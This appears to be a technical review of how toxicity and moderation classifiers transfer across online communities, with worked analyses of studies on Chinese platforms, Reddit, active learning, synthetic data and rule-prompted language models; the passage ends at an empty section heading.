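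In *How Well Do Hate Speech, Toxicity, Abusive and Offensive Language Classification Models Generalize Across Datasets?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) trained 1,698 classifiers on nine English datasets and used another model to find which features predicted success on other datasets. Classifiers did well on another dataset only if they did well on their own. Performance also depended on the categories of the training and test labels, and on the share of words in the new data that were missing from the training data. Labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" transferred better than "hate speech", perhaps because their definitions are broader.

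*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) likewise found that some datasets transfer better than others, and that combining datasets helps even when the total amount of training data stays the same.

### Vocabulary overlap and proxy A-distance

Before labelling anything, a team can measure how much two communities' language differs. The simplest measure is the Jaccard index, the number of words that occur in both communities divided by the number that occur in either. If one forum uses 8,000 different words, another uses 6,000 and they share 4,000, the index is 4,000 / 10,000, or 0.40. A word that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs in every thread, and the result depends on how many comments the team collects.

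Proxy A-distance instead measures how easily a classifier can tell which community a comment comes from. The procedure in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) mixes examples from both sources and splits them at random into two halves. It trains several simple classifiers on one half to guess the source, tests them on the other half, and takes the lowest error rate, e. The distance is

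2(1 − 2e).

If the two sources contribute equally and the classifier can only guess, its error rate e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it always identifies the source correctly, the distance is 2. An error rate of 10% gives 2 × (1 − 0.2), or 1.6.

Neither measure uses the labels, so neither reflects what each community removes. A classifier might still transfer well between two forums that discuss different games but remove the same insults, even though the distance between them would be large. If two political subreddits discussed the same news in the same words but removed opposite opinions, their distance would be near 0, and a classifier trained on one would be of little use in the other.

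### Offensive comments on four Chinese platforms

Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, compared these distances with a classifier's actual performance. They fine-tuned a Chinese version of RoBERTa on COLD, a dataset of 37,480 comments about race, gender and region from the microblogging site Weibo and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. On COLD's own test set, the classifier had a recall of 88% and an F1 of 79% on offensive comments.

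They then tested it on 500 comments from each of four platforms: Weibo, Zhihu, the forum site Tieba and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. Between 33% and 50% of the comments in each set were offensive. The table shows results before and after the extra training described below. The false positive rates were calculated from the published precision and recall, and the last column is the F1 of a program that flags every comment.

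| Platform | Proxy A-distance from COLD | Recall, before and after | False positive rate, before and after | F1, before and after | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu | 1.69 | 14%, 49% | 9%, 30% | 22%, 47% | 50% |
| Weibo | 1.67 | 34%, 61% | 11%, 33% | 43%, 54% | 49% |
| Tieba | 1.32 | 49%, 73% | 31%, 42% | 55%, 68% | 66% |
| Zhihu | 0.96 | 53%, 68% | 31%, 33% | 56%, 66% | 63% |

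The distance of 1.69 for Xiaohongshu means the source classifier was wrong only about 8% of the time, compared with 26% for Zhihu. F1 before the extra training falls steadily as the distance grows, which Ren and colleagues take as evidence that larger gaps make transfer harder.

Four platforms is a small sample, however, and F1 also depends on how common offensive comments are. The difference between recall and the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on this, was 22 points on both Weibo and Zhihu before the extra training, although Weibo was much farther from COLD.

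The classifier did worst on Xiaohongshu by either measure, at 5 points. The reason may be that most offensive comments there were veiled (86%, against 51% to 62% elsewhere), rather than distance. The classifier missed many veiled insults on every platform. One comment on Weibo, for example, asked why someone who would die eventually didn't carry a coffin around every day.

The distances also depend on how researchers collected the comments. COLD contains Weibo comments, yet the new Weibo sample was almost as far from it as the Xiaohongshu sample was. The two closest samples by proxy A-distance were Weibo and Xiaohongshu, which Ren and colleagues had collected themselves from trending topics. The two closest by vocabulary overlap were Tieba and Zhihu, whose comments came from the same older dataset.

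To adapt the classifier, Ren and colleagues looked for hard examples, meaning comments from the new platforms that it misclassified. They chose errors made with at least 85% confidence, which were often veiled insults, and errors made with at most 60% confidence, which often contained platform slang. They kept 50 false positives and 50 false negatives per platform, 400 comments in total, and trained on 320 of them. Finding 400 errors requires people to check more than 400 comments, so the method takes more labelling than the size of the training set suggests.

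Recall rose by 15 to 35 points, but the false positive rate roughly tripled on Weibo and Xiaohongshu. The gap between recall and the false positive rate widened by 6 to 14 points on every platform, so the classifier got better at telling the comments apart. On three platforms, its final F1 was still only slightly higher than flagging every comment would give, and on Xiaohongshu it was lower.

Hard examples worked better than random ones. Over five runs, F1 averaged across the platforms was 54.0% with 320 hard examples and 37.2% with 320 random ones, compared with 43.8% before any extra training. With equal class ratios and 271 examples in each group, the averages were 47.8% for hard examples and 41.3% for random ones. The "after" figures in the table average 58.7%, well above the five-run average of 54.0%, so they probably come from an unusually good run.

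Labelling problems explain part of the remaining error. The labellers agreed on 92.5% of the Zhihu comments they compared but only 62.5% of those from Tieba. Ren and colleagues checked 192 comments where the original classifier's output differed from the label. They judged that the classifier was wrong on 59% of these, the label was wrong on 18% and 22% were borderline.

### Otome players on Weibo and Reddit

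*Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* compares communities that share an interest but differ in platform and language. Its detectors flagged 22.2% of posts in the general otome community on Weibo as toxic and 3.7% on Reddit. For general gaming communities, the rates were 3.4% on Weibo and 3.7% on Reddit. Two experienced otome players labelled the test posts from both platforms using the same definition, so the study doesn't compare two sets of moderators with different standards.

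The detectors were DeepSeek-V3 (2024, updated in 2025) for Weibo and GPT-4o mini (2024) for Reddit, chosen because each had the best F1 on its platform. Their errors are too small to explain the gap between the platforms. Correcting for them, by multiplying the flagged share by precision and dividing by recall, gives a share of about 23% for Weibo and leaves Reddit's at 3.7%, assuming that the error rates on the test posts hold for the rest.

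How the posts were collected may explain more of the difference in toxicity between Weibo and Reddit. The general Weibo posts came from a keyword search of the whole platform, which also picked up posts by outsiders mocking the players. The Reddit posts came from r/otomegames, which volunteers moderate, and the study left out removed posts. The difference is smaller but still clear between dedicated fan communities. In Weibo's communities for three otome games, between 6.1% and 14.1% of posts were toxic, compared with 2.9% to 4.7% in the otome subreddits.

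Toxic posts also had different targets. In the general community on Weibo, 47% of them targeted players, compared with 10% on Reddit, where fictional characters were the most common target, at 36%. A classifier trained on the Reddit posts would therefore have few examples of the abuse that players receive on Weibo.

The two detectors missed similar shares of toxic posts, 20% on Weibo and 22% on Reddit. On Weibo, the missed posts were often insults disguised with similar-sounding characters or abbreviations, or references that only insiders understand. On Reddit, they were more often sarcasm and slang specific to the genre. The Weibo detector also wrongly flagged sarcastic complaints about game companies, while the Reddit detector wrongly flagged swearing used for emphasis, as in an outburst about a game's ending.

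Results on one platform would have been a poor guide to choosing a detector for the other. DeepSeek-V3's F1 was 0.82 on Weibo but 0.64 on Reddit, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.75 and 0.78. The larger GPT-4o (2024) found 40% of the toxic posts on Weibo and only 10% on Reddit. Because the two platforms also differ in language, these results can't show how the models would do in two English-speaking communities.

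### The same community at a later date

A community's later posts also differ from the ones a classifier was trained on, because its members adopt new words and argue about new subjects. *HALTT* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hate speech classifiers performed much worse on data from long before or long after their training period.

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore. Most models were worse at detecting hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o had the highest overall score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 76.2% in 2017 to 60.3% in 2022, while its F1 on other posts stayed at about 74%. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suspect that models rely on older meanings of words, such as reading "gammon" as ham when it has become a political insult.

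Most of the fall in GPT-4o's F1 probably has a simpler cause, which is that hateful posts were less common in the 2022 sample. One small model, FLAN-T5-small (2022), didn't identify a single hateful post in any year, so its F1 on other posts can be used to estimate the share of hateful posts in the sample. That share was about 50% in 2017 and 29% in 2022. With those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply a recall of about 81% in both years and a false positive rate that rose from about 31% to 36%. If its error rates had stayed at their 2017 level, its F1 in 2022 would have been about 64%, so the lower share of hateful posts accounts for roughly 13 of the 16 points.

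A second experiment tests the effect of new words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences in which a recently coined word replaced another without changing the meaning. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and Perspective did so in 2.9%. Some of these differences might also have occurred with an ordinary synonym, which the experiment didn't test.

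Retraining on recent comments can limit the drop in performance. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on earlier comments from Civil Comments and tested it on later ones. It then updated the classifier using recent comments that were hard for it to classify, including likely misses, likely false alarms and uncertain cases. The update raised recall on toxic comments from 84.5% to 87.8% and improved accuracy.

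Xin and colleagues warn that a classifier may start missing more abuse even if the community's language hardly changes overall. Their system therefore monitors several kinds of change separately, including a rise in the share of comments that are toxic but missed. Measuring that share directly requires people to keep labelling some recent comments.

### Hiding the source from the model

Adversarial training tries to prevent poor transfer by stopping the model from learning where a comment came from. The model has three parts. An encoder turns each comment into a list of numbers, a label classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the comment breaks the rules, and a source classifier uses them to guess the community. The two classifiers each learn to reduce their own error. The encoder learns to minimise

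L(label) − λ × L(source),

where L is the loss of each classifier and λ controls how much hiding the source matters. The minus sign rewards the encoder for making the source classifier fail. The target community's comments need no labels, because only the source classifier has to use them.

If the method works perfectly, guessing a comment's source is no more accurate than chance, and the proxy A-distance between the encoded comments is 0. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* reports that the method lowered this distance on Amazon product reviews. But a lower distance doesn't guarantee better moderation, and hiding the source completely can itself cause errors.

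If the encoded comments have the same distribution in two communities, the label classifier must flag the same share of comments, f, in both, because the encoded comments are its only input. Suppose 22.2% of comments are toxic in one community and 3.7% in the other, as in the otome estimates. The classifier then misclassifies at least |22.2% − f| of the comments in the first and |f − 3.7%| in the second, so the two error rates add up to at least 18.5 percentage points for any f.

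*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) adds the assumptions that a post depends on the writer's motivation, the target and the style, and that the platform influences all three. Its method, CADET, encodes these four factors separately, uses adversarial training to remove traces of the platform from the other three, and predicts the label from motivation alone. It also switches the encoded style between open and veiled, and penalises the model if its prediction changes.

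Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model trained on open hate could recognise veiled hate, and the reverse. The table gives the average F1 over four datasets for CADET, for an earlier causal method called HateWATCH, and for RoBERTa without these additions.

| Method | Trained on open hate, tested on veiled | Trained on veiled hate, tested on open |
|---|---|---|
| CADET | 81.5% | 90.8% |
| HateWATCH | 70.0% | 72.8% |
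| RoBERTa | 59.5% | 74.3% |

These gains are large, but they are partly due to one weak baseline result. On one dataset, RoBERTa trained on open hate had a recall of 100% and a precision of 14%, which suggests it flagged almost everything. A better threshold might have helped. The benefit of hiding the platform is also uncertain. In one test, removing the adversarial part lowered F1 from 99% to 86%, but removing it and four other parts lowered it only to 94%.

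More importantly, the experiment changes the style of the hate speech but not the community. It shows that CADET can help with veiled insults, a major problem on the Chinese platforms, but it doesn't measure transfer from one set of moderators to another.

A deeper objection is that hiding the community also hides real differences between communities' rules. Zhao and colleagues' causal diagram has an arrow from the platform to the label, since whether a post counts as hateful depends partly on where it appears. Yet CADET tries to remove information about the platform from the factor it uses to predict the label. Removing it matters little for personal attacks but a lot for cases such as the thank-you comments in r/askscience.

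## Training with few local labels

Labels from the community itself avoid most of the problems of a borrowed classifier, but a new or small community has few such labels. Other communities have plenty of labels but hardly any violations among them. Almost any further label would help a forum with 300 decisions, half of them removals. Moderators of a forum with 50,000 acceptable comments and 50 violations need a way to find more violations, because another thousand acceptable comments would add almost nothing, much as tripling the Wikipedia data changed little.

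### Fifty violations in 5,000 comments

If 1% of comments break the rules, a random sample of 5,000 contains about 50 violations. Suppose a team keeps all 50 for testing, which leaves none to train on, and the classifier flags 40 of them. Measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 89%. The interval comes from Wilson's formula,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

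where p is the measured recall, n the number of violations and z is 1.96.

| Random comments labelled | Violations among them | Flagged | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 400 | 76% to 83% |

The same 5,000 labels measure the false positive rate fairly well, because 4,950 of them are for acceptable comments. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of those comments, the interval is only 9.2% to 10.9%. The team can't measure recall as precisely, because only 50 of the labels are for violations. Two classifiers whose recall differs by five points would differ by only two or three comments in this sample.

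### Letting the classifier choose what to label

Active learning uses a classifier's own scores to decide which comments people label next. It works as a loop:

1. People label a small starting set that includes at least a few violations.
2. The team trains a classifier on all the labels so far.
3. The classifier scores the unlabelled comments.
4. People label a batch of the comments that seem most informative, and the team returns to step 2.

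The loop ends when the budget runs out or the results stop improving. The usual way to pick informative comments is uncertainty sampling, which selects those with scores closest to 0.5. Given three comments with scores of 0.03, 0.48 and 0.97, people would label the one with 0.48.

*A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives two likely reasons why choosing examples near the boundary between the classes requires fewer labels than choosing them at random. These examples show where the boundary lies, and violations are more common among them than in the data as a whole.

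When 1% of comments break the rules, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no violations, so researchers often use keywords to choose the first comments to label.

### How few labels were enough

Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this process with labeled data, revealing labels only for the texts the classifier selected. From the Wikipedia attack data and Founta's tweets, they built pools of 20,000 texts with 50%, 10% or 5% abuse. They started with 20 texts chosen by keyword, added batches of 50 up to a total of 2,000, and trained a small version of RoBERTa (2019) from scratch after each batch. The last column shows how many labels the classifier needed to reach 90% of the macro-F1 it got when trained on all 20,000.

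| Pool | Macro-F1, all 20,000 labels | Best macro-F1, at most 2,000 chosen labels | Labels needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 50% abuse | 92.0% | 92.0% | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 10% abuse | 85.9% | 86.6% | 170 |
| Wikipedia, 5% abuse | 80.7% | 85.5% | 220 |
| Tweets, 50% abuse | 93.9% | 93.8% | 170 |
| Tweets, 10% abuse | 90.4% | 90.2% | 220 |
| Tweets, 5% abuse | 84.4% | 85.6% | 300 |

A few hundred labels is very few, but reaching 90% of the macro-F1 obtained by training on all the data is easier than it sounds. In the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, that target is a macro-F1 of about 73%. Nearly any classifier has an F1 of around 97% on the acceptable comments there, so it can reach the target with an F1 of roughly 48% on the abusive ones, compared with about 64% after training on all the data.

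Most of the reduction in labels also comes from the pre-trained language model rather than from choosing which comments to label. On the two imbalanced Wikipedia pools, random selection needed only 100 to 150 more labels to reach the same performance. Avoiding those extra labels is useful for a volunteer team, but the reduction is small compared with the difference between 300 labels and 20,000.

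On the Wikipedia pool with 5% abuse, the classifier trained on 2,000 chosen labels beat the one trained on 20,000 by five points. Its score comes from the best round of the simulation, and a real team couldn't tell which round was best without a large test set. The chosen comments also approached an even split between abusive and acceptable, so class weights might give some of the same gain.

Kirk and colleagues also tested the Wikipedia classifiers on tweets and the tweet classifiers on Wikipedia. Active learning's lead over random selection was larger in these tests than on the source each classifier was trained on. This is an easy test of transfer, since classifiers trained on either dataset perform nearly as well on the other.

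A community would need more labels than the table suggests. The simulation used another 5,000 labelled texts to measure its results, and even at its rarest, abuse made up 5% of the pool. Comments the classifier is uncertain about may also take longer to judge and be more distressing. If a third of 300 chosen comments are abusive, the labellers read 100 abusive comments, as many as in 2,000 random comments if 5% are abusive.

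### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

Markov and colleagues used active learning on much rarer violations, in prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models. In each round, the latest classifier scored a large random sample of these prompts. The system then chose some to label at random, some from those that scored above a threshold for a category of violation, and some from those with scores closest to 0.5. It also limited how much of the selection could come from any one type of source, to keep it varied.

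The test of the method started with 6,000 labelled texts from public data and ran for three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts and people labelled about 2,000. The last two columns of the table show the measured rates applied to one round.

| Category | Share, random selection | Share, active learning | Found in 2,000, random | Found in 2,000, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
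| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 30 | 511 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11 | 128 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 1 | 13 |
| Any violation | 3.4% | 40.5% | 69 | 809 |

The classifier improved more with active learning than with random selection in every category. But for hateful threats, a 22-fold increase still produced only about 13 examples per round. Only a very busy subreddit could score 500,000 new comments three times, so others would have fewer candidates to choose from.

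### Violations the classifier can't see

Choosing by score finds more of what the classifier already half recognises. Suppose that a forum's pool of 10,000 comments contains 60 open insults and 40 insults in a code that only members understand. The first classifier learnt from open insults and gives the coded ones a score of 0.02, the same as ordinary chat. People label the 500 comments with scores closest to 0.5, find many open insults and no coded ones, and retrain. The coded insults still score 0.02. If the classifier ends up catching every open insult, measured recall is too high, as it was with user reports: 100% instead of 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

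If the team adds 100 random comments to each round, a single round has a 33% chance of including a coded insult, and ten rounds have a 98% chance if each draws on new comments with the same mix. Although 99 in 100 of these random comments are acceptable, without them the team might never learn that the code exists. *Active Data Discovery* (2022), which studies this problem in general terms, notes that a model always misclassifies rare kinds of data that are missing from its labelled examples.

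Very low prevalence makes the problem worse. According to *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020), uncertainty sampling tends to balance the classes when the imbalance is moderate, but under extreme imbalance it can use up the whole labeling budget before finding one rare example. One remedy is to have people search for violations. This costs more per comment but is worth it when violations are rare enough, although people can search only for the violations they think of.

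*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) points out that most tests of active learning at 1% prevalence or below used older models. It also criticises how researchers measure success. For example, one earlier study started from a keyword search and found that active learning with BERT improved recall, but it measured recall over all the target texts together. Its result therefore doesn't show whether the method found kinds of text that the keywords had missed or only more of the kinds they had caught.

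A team can also use the random labels to estimate prevalence, which it can't do with labels chosen by keyword.

A compromise is to draw comments at random but give uncertain ones a higher chance of selection. *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (2019) found that this reduced accuracy only slightly compared with always taking the most uncertain examples, and could help when the starting set was badly chosen. A coded insult with a score of 0.02 would still have a low chance of selection, so reserving some labels for a purely random sample seems safer.

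### Votes from 100 subreddits

A community without its own labels can also use the decisions of other communities' moderators. An early version, the Bag of Communities (Georgia Tech, 2017), used text from nine communities to recognise abuse in a tenth. Five of the nine, including 4chan, were full of abuse, and the other four, including the heavily moderated MetaFilter, were supportive.

*Crossmod* (2019) presents a tool that combines classifiers trained on past moderation decisions from 100 subreddits. Tessa, Moreo and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation*, describe the tool as a way to serve communities with no moderation history. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) combines such classifiers by counting how many would remove a comment, as the study of Reddit's shared norms does. Each classifier has equal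 weight, however little its source community resembles the new community.

Giving each subreddit's classifier an equal vote works for norms that nearly every subreddit shares, but it can't detect violations of a local rule. A thank-you comment that only r/askscience removes would get about one vote in 100 for removal.

In the test of Crossmod, four moderators reviewed comments from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers each. The tool's accuracy was 86% and its recall was over 87.5%, and the moderators said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged. If these figures all describe the same comments, about 83% of the comments were violations, so flagging every comment would have been about 83% accurate. In ordinary threads, where only a few percent of comments are violations, a much larger share of the flags would be wrong.

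Park and colleagues got a weaker result when they estimated how many violations stay online. They used the same kind of vote with 97 subreddit classifiers and checked 1,000 comments by hand. Only 28% of the comments with 90 or more votes broke a shared norm, compared with 1% of those with fewer than 80. Counting breaches of local rules would raise the 28%, but it is far below 95%.

Of the comments that Crossmod flagged, 98.3% were still online. The tool may have found violations that moderators had missed, or moderators may be stricter when a researcher asks them than in their daily work. The result also isn't good evidence about new communities, because subreddits of that size may have been among the 100 that supplied the training data.

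### Weighting the sources

*MoMoE* gives more weight to sources that resemble the comment being classified. One version has seven experts, each a language model trained on the removals of one subreddit, such as r/science or r/politics. Another has five experts, each for one type of violation, such as incivility or spam. The experts are copies of Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral NeMo (both 2024).

The system can set the weights in two ways. A classifier can guess which of the seven subreddits a comment comes from, and its probabilities become the weights. Alternatively, the system measures how similar the comment's meaning is to each source's comments, giving similarities s₁ to s₇, and calculates

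wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / 0.1) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / 0.1).

It removes the comment if the experts who vote for removal have a combined weight above 0.5. For example, if the two most relevant experts have weights of 0.30 and 0.25 and both vote to remove, their combined weight is 0.55, so it removes the comment even if the other five disagree, whereas a simple majority vote would keep it.

With the first method, a single expert had more than half the weight in 73% of cases and so decided alone. With the second, 87% of decisions needed at least three experts. When the system used weighted votes, similarity gave better results, which suggests that combining several sources is more useful than finding the single best match.

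The test covered 30 subreddits that none of the experts had been trained on. The best version, which used Mistral and majority voting among the subreddit experts, had an F1 of 72%, compared with 66% for a single Mistral model trained on all seven subreddits together. But half of the test comments were removed comments, so a program that flags everything would have an F1 of 67%. The table gives precision and recall for the Llama experts with similarity weights and for two general models without this training. The false positive rates are approximate and were calculated using the equal class sizes.

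| Method | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit experts | 73% | 63% | 43% | 67% |
| Violation-type experts | 80% | 53% | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 44% | 78% | 12% | 57% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 38% | 82% | 8% | 52% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The subreddit experts and the two general models have nearly the same gap between recall and the false positive rate, 30 to 32 points. The experts' higher F1 therefore comes from flagging more comments rather than from better distinguishing violations from acceptable comments. For the violation-type experts the gap is only 9 points. The paper recommends them because their F1 is steadier, between 58% and 69% across subreddits, but a method that flags most comments will have a steady F1 on balanced tests.

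The subreddit experts varied more, from 45% in r/hillaryclinton to 78% in r/Overwatch. r/hillaryclinton was devoted to one candidate and may have had standards that none of the seven sources shared.

The paper also tested the Mistral subreddit experts on these two subreddits with only 5% violations. Under majority voting, AUC was 0.90 in r/Overwatch and 0.71 in r/hillaryclinton, slightly higher than for the single model trained on all seven sources. Macro-F1 was 0.49 and 0.47, about what a program that flags nothing would get. In r/Overwatch, the experts evidently ranked comments well but flagged far too many. A small labeled sample from the subreddit could help there, because choosing a better threshold takes far fewer labels than training a model.

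### Generated examples

When no real examples are available, developers can ask a language model to write some. Markov and colleagues did this for self-harm, a category where they had trouble finding public data. They gave GPT-3 (2020) instructions that combined random details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text and a word that had to appear. For categories that were still rare after several rounds of active learning, they gave the model real violations as examples and had people label what it wrote.

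OpenAI's researchers also filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with a social group or an object like a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither the group's name nor the insult is hateful on its own. The table shows the classifier's average precision on OpenAI's own traffic when trained first with about 90,000 public examples, then with 69,000 curated synthetic ones added, and finally with 60,000 labelled texts from that traffic.

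| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With local labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 41.7% | 55.1% | 84.3% |
| Harassment | 25.8% | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| Self-harm | 6.3% | 8.6% | 62.1% |
| Graphic violence | 16.5% | 9.3% | 44.3% |

The synthetic examples helped most with hateful content, which they were written to address. Adding local labels then brought larger gains in all four categories. Borrowed data also helped less once those labels were available. Adversarial training, which hides the source of a text from the model, raised average precision on self-harm from 6.3% to 28.1% with public data alone, but only from 62.1% to 63.2% with local labels.

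Adding many generated texts didn't make up for leaving their labels unchecked. Markov and colleagues' classifier got worse when they added twice as many generated texts as they had real labelled ones and took each label from the instruction used to generate the text instead of from a person.

### What ToxSyn-PT found across domains

In *ToxSyn-PT*, Brito, Dollis and colleagues (2026) generated a whole dataset of 53,274 Portuguese sentences, most of them about nine minority groups. They wrote 160 example sentences about Black people and women, half toxic and half not. GPT-4o mini (2024) used these to write about all nine groups, following 26 templates for types of argument, such as playing down a group's problems. It then wrote a toxic and a harmless paraphrase of each sentence, and generated a final batch using the enlarged collection as examples. Brito and colleagues also added harmless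 sentences that mentioned no minority.

The researchers filtered the paraphrases lightly, standardising the names of the groups and discarding about 8% of the paraphrases because the target matched none of the nine groups. Three native speakers labelled 5,208 test sentences without seeing the intended labels, and changed about 6% of the toxicity labels. Nobody checked the training sentences this way.

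Brito and colleagues trained BERTimbau, a 2020 Portuguese version of BERT, on this dataset and on several collections of social media comments. The table shows the share of toxic texts each classifier found. ToxiGen is another machine-generated dataset, which they translated from English into Portuguese.

| Tested on | Trained on ToLD-BR (tweets) | Trained on OLID-BR (social media) | Trained on ToxSyn-PT |
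|---|---|---|---|
| ToLD-BR | 78% | 95% | 17% |
| OLID-BR | 70% | 94% | 47% |
| ToxiGen | 9% | 19% | 77% |
| ToxSyn-PT | 0.4% | 20% | 94% |

The fall from 94% to 17% doesn't by itself show that generated text is poor training data. Only 124 examples in ToLD-BR are labelled as abuse of a minority group, so most of its toxic tweets probably contain other kinds of insult, which ToxSyn-PT was not meant to cover. Brito and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of dataset represent different tasks.

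They see the 77% on ToxiGen as evidence that their sentences capture the general patterns of hate against groups. But language models generated both datasets, so the classifier may have learnt the phrasing typical of such models. In a fairer test, on real comments that attack minorities, separate classifiers for each group had an average macro-recall of 64%, compared with 70% on ToxiGen. If macro-recall here is the average of the recall for both classes, as it normally is, guessing would score 50%.

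### Does generated text add variety?

ToxSyn-PT has varied wording and, unlike other Portuguese datasets, includes harmless sentences about the groups that abuse usually targets. It is less clear that the abuse itself is varied. The researchers wrote no examples for seven of the nine groups, so the abuse reflects the templates and GPT-4o mini's associations with prejudice against those groups. The published examples are complete, rather formal sentences, such as a question about whether Muslims' "history of conflicts" complicates their search for acceptance. Brito and colleagues acknowledge that fixed templates may leave out new or local forms of hate and that the model's output may be repetitive.

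A generator can also base its examples on a community's real violations, which brings the text closer to local language. But these examples will still be variations on what moderators have already found. In the forum with coded insults, a generator given only open insults will write more open insults. The training set will look larger and more varied, but the classifier's recall on coded insults will stay at zero.

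OpenAI's templates worked under better conditions because the researchers knew which mistake they wanted to correct. A community could also generate examples to correct a known mistake, such as a classifier flagging a harmless slang word, and have moderators check the labels.

The team can find out whether the examples help by training the classifier with and without them and testing both versions on real comments, including some chosen at random. If the test includes only 50 real violations, the difference would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance even if the version trained with the examples caught five more violations than the other and missed none that the other caught.

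## Using written rules in place of past labels

A new community usually has written rules before it has any moderation history. Its moderators could give those rules to a general language model and use it to check whether each comment breaks one, without labelling past comments. When a rule changed, they would only have to edit its wording instead of collecting new examples and retraining.

Written rules can replace past labels if they cover what moderators remove, the model applies them as moderators understand them, and moderators enforce them. Enforcement is often patchy. If a model had flagged every breach of the eight common norms on large subreddits in 2020, only about one in ten of its flags would have matched a removal.

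### Small models with local labels, large models with the rules

In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 15 popular subreddits. They took 10,000 comments from each, half of which moderators had removed, and used 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They fine-tuned three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral NeMo (all 2024), separately for each subreddit. They tested these against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+ (all 2024), which they did not fine-tune. Every model received the comment, the comment before it and the subreddit's rules.

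The table shows the best small model and two versions of GPT-4o. Mistral's precision and the last two columns are calculated from the published averages, so they are approximate.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Precision at 5% removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, fine-tuned locally | 77.9% | 77.7% | 78% | 22% | 16% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 65.8% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 13% | 15% |
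| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 67.7% | 55.7% | 73.6% | 20% | 13% |

Local training raised the number of flags and also made Mistral much better than the August version of GPT-4o at telling removed comments from the rest. Mistral's recall exceeded its false positive rate by 56 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o.

One of the large models had the highest precision in 14 of the 15 subreddits, largely because of Command R+, whose precision averaged 85.5%. GPT-4o's precision was no higher than Mistral's on average. Command R+ was no more accurate than GPT-4o, which implies that Command R+ identified at most about 38% of the removed comments.

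Zhan and colleagues suggest using large models to remove comments automatically, because they flag fewer harmless comments, and small models to send comments to moderators. But if moderators removed 5% of comments, even Command R+ would have a precision of only about 24%. Some of the flags counted as wrong would be violations that moderators had missed. An estimated 6.25% of the comments left online in large subreddits in 2016–17 broke a common norm. GPT-4o flagged about 13% of the comments left online in this test, so up to half of those flags could have been right.

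The paper includes tests on r/changemyview and r/AskReddit in which removed comments made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Mistral's AUC was between 0.78 and 0.79 at all three levels, and GPT-4o's was between 0.68 and 0.70. Since AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, these tests confirm the ranking from the balanced data but don't show how many flags would be wrong.

The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, while the rules came from Reddit's API, which returns a subreddit's current rules. GPT-4o may therefore have applied rules that didn't exist when moderators made their decisions. The fine-tuned models could learn the older standard from the labels, so the comparison probably favours them.

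Labelled examples in the prompt did little to close the gap. In the five subreddits where the large models did best, adding two or four examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than four points or lowered it. The result could depend heavily on the examples. On r/politics, GPT-4o mini was right 62.1% of the time with two examples and 69.8% with four.

The same rules can also produce different decisions after a model update. Between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, recall fell by 11 points, and the newer version missed 2,166 removed comments that the older one had caught. In a community that relied on the model, moderation would have become more lenient even though the rules had not changed. Moderators who run an open model themselves avoid this because they decide when to update it.

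### When another subreddit's labels do better

Local labels didn't help everywhere. The small models averaged 91% accuracy on r/changemyview but only 60% on r/AskReddit, where Llama and Gemma models trained on ten other subreddits beat the ones trained on r/AskReddit itself. Perhaps r/AskReddit's removals depend on things the text doesn't show.

Zhan and colleagues looked more closely at transfer to three subreddits. The best model borrowed from another community reached 75% accuracy on r/IAmA, 65% on r/askscience and 80% on r/movies. These scores beat the best large model's clearly on the first two but by only 0.1% on r/movies. However, the average borrowed model scored only 64%, 58% and 69%, and a community without labels couldn't tell which one to choose.

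Comparing the subreddits' rules did not help with that choice. For each of the three small models and 15 target subreddits, the researchers tested whether sources with more similar rules gave better accuracy. Two of these 45 tests were statistically significant at the 5% level, about as many as would be expected by chance. If written rules largely determined what moderators remove, the pattern should be clearer, although large subreddits may have rules too alike for this test to detect it.

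### What the written rules leave out

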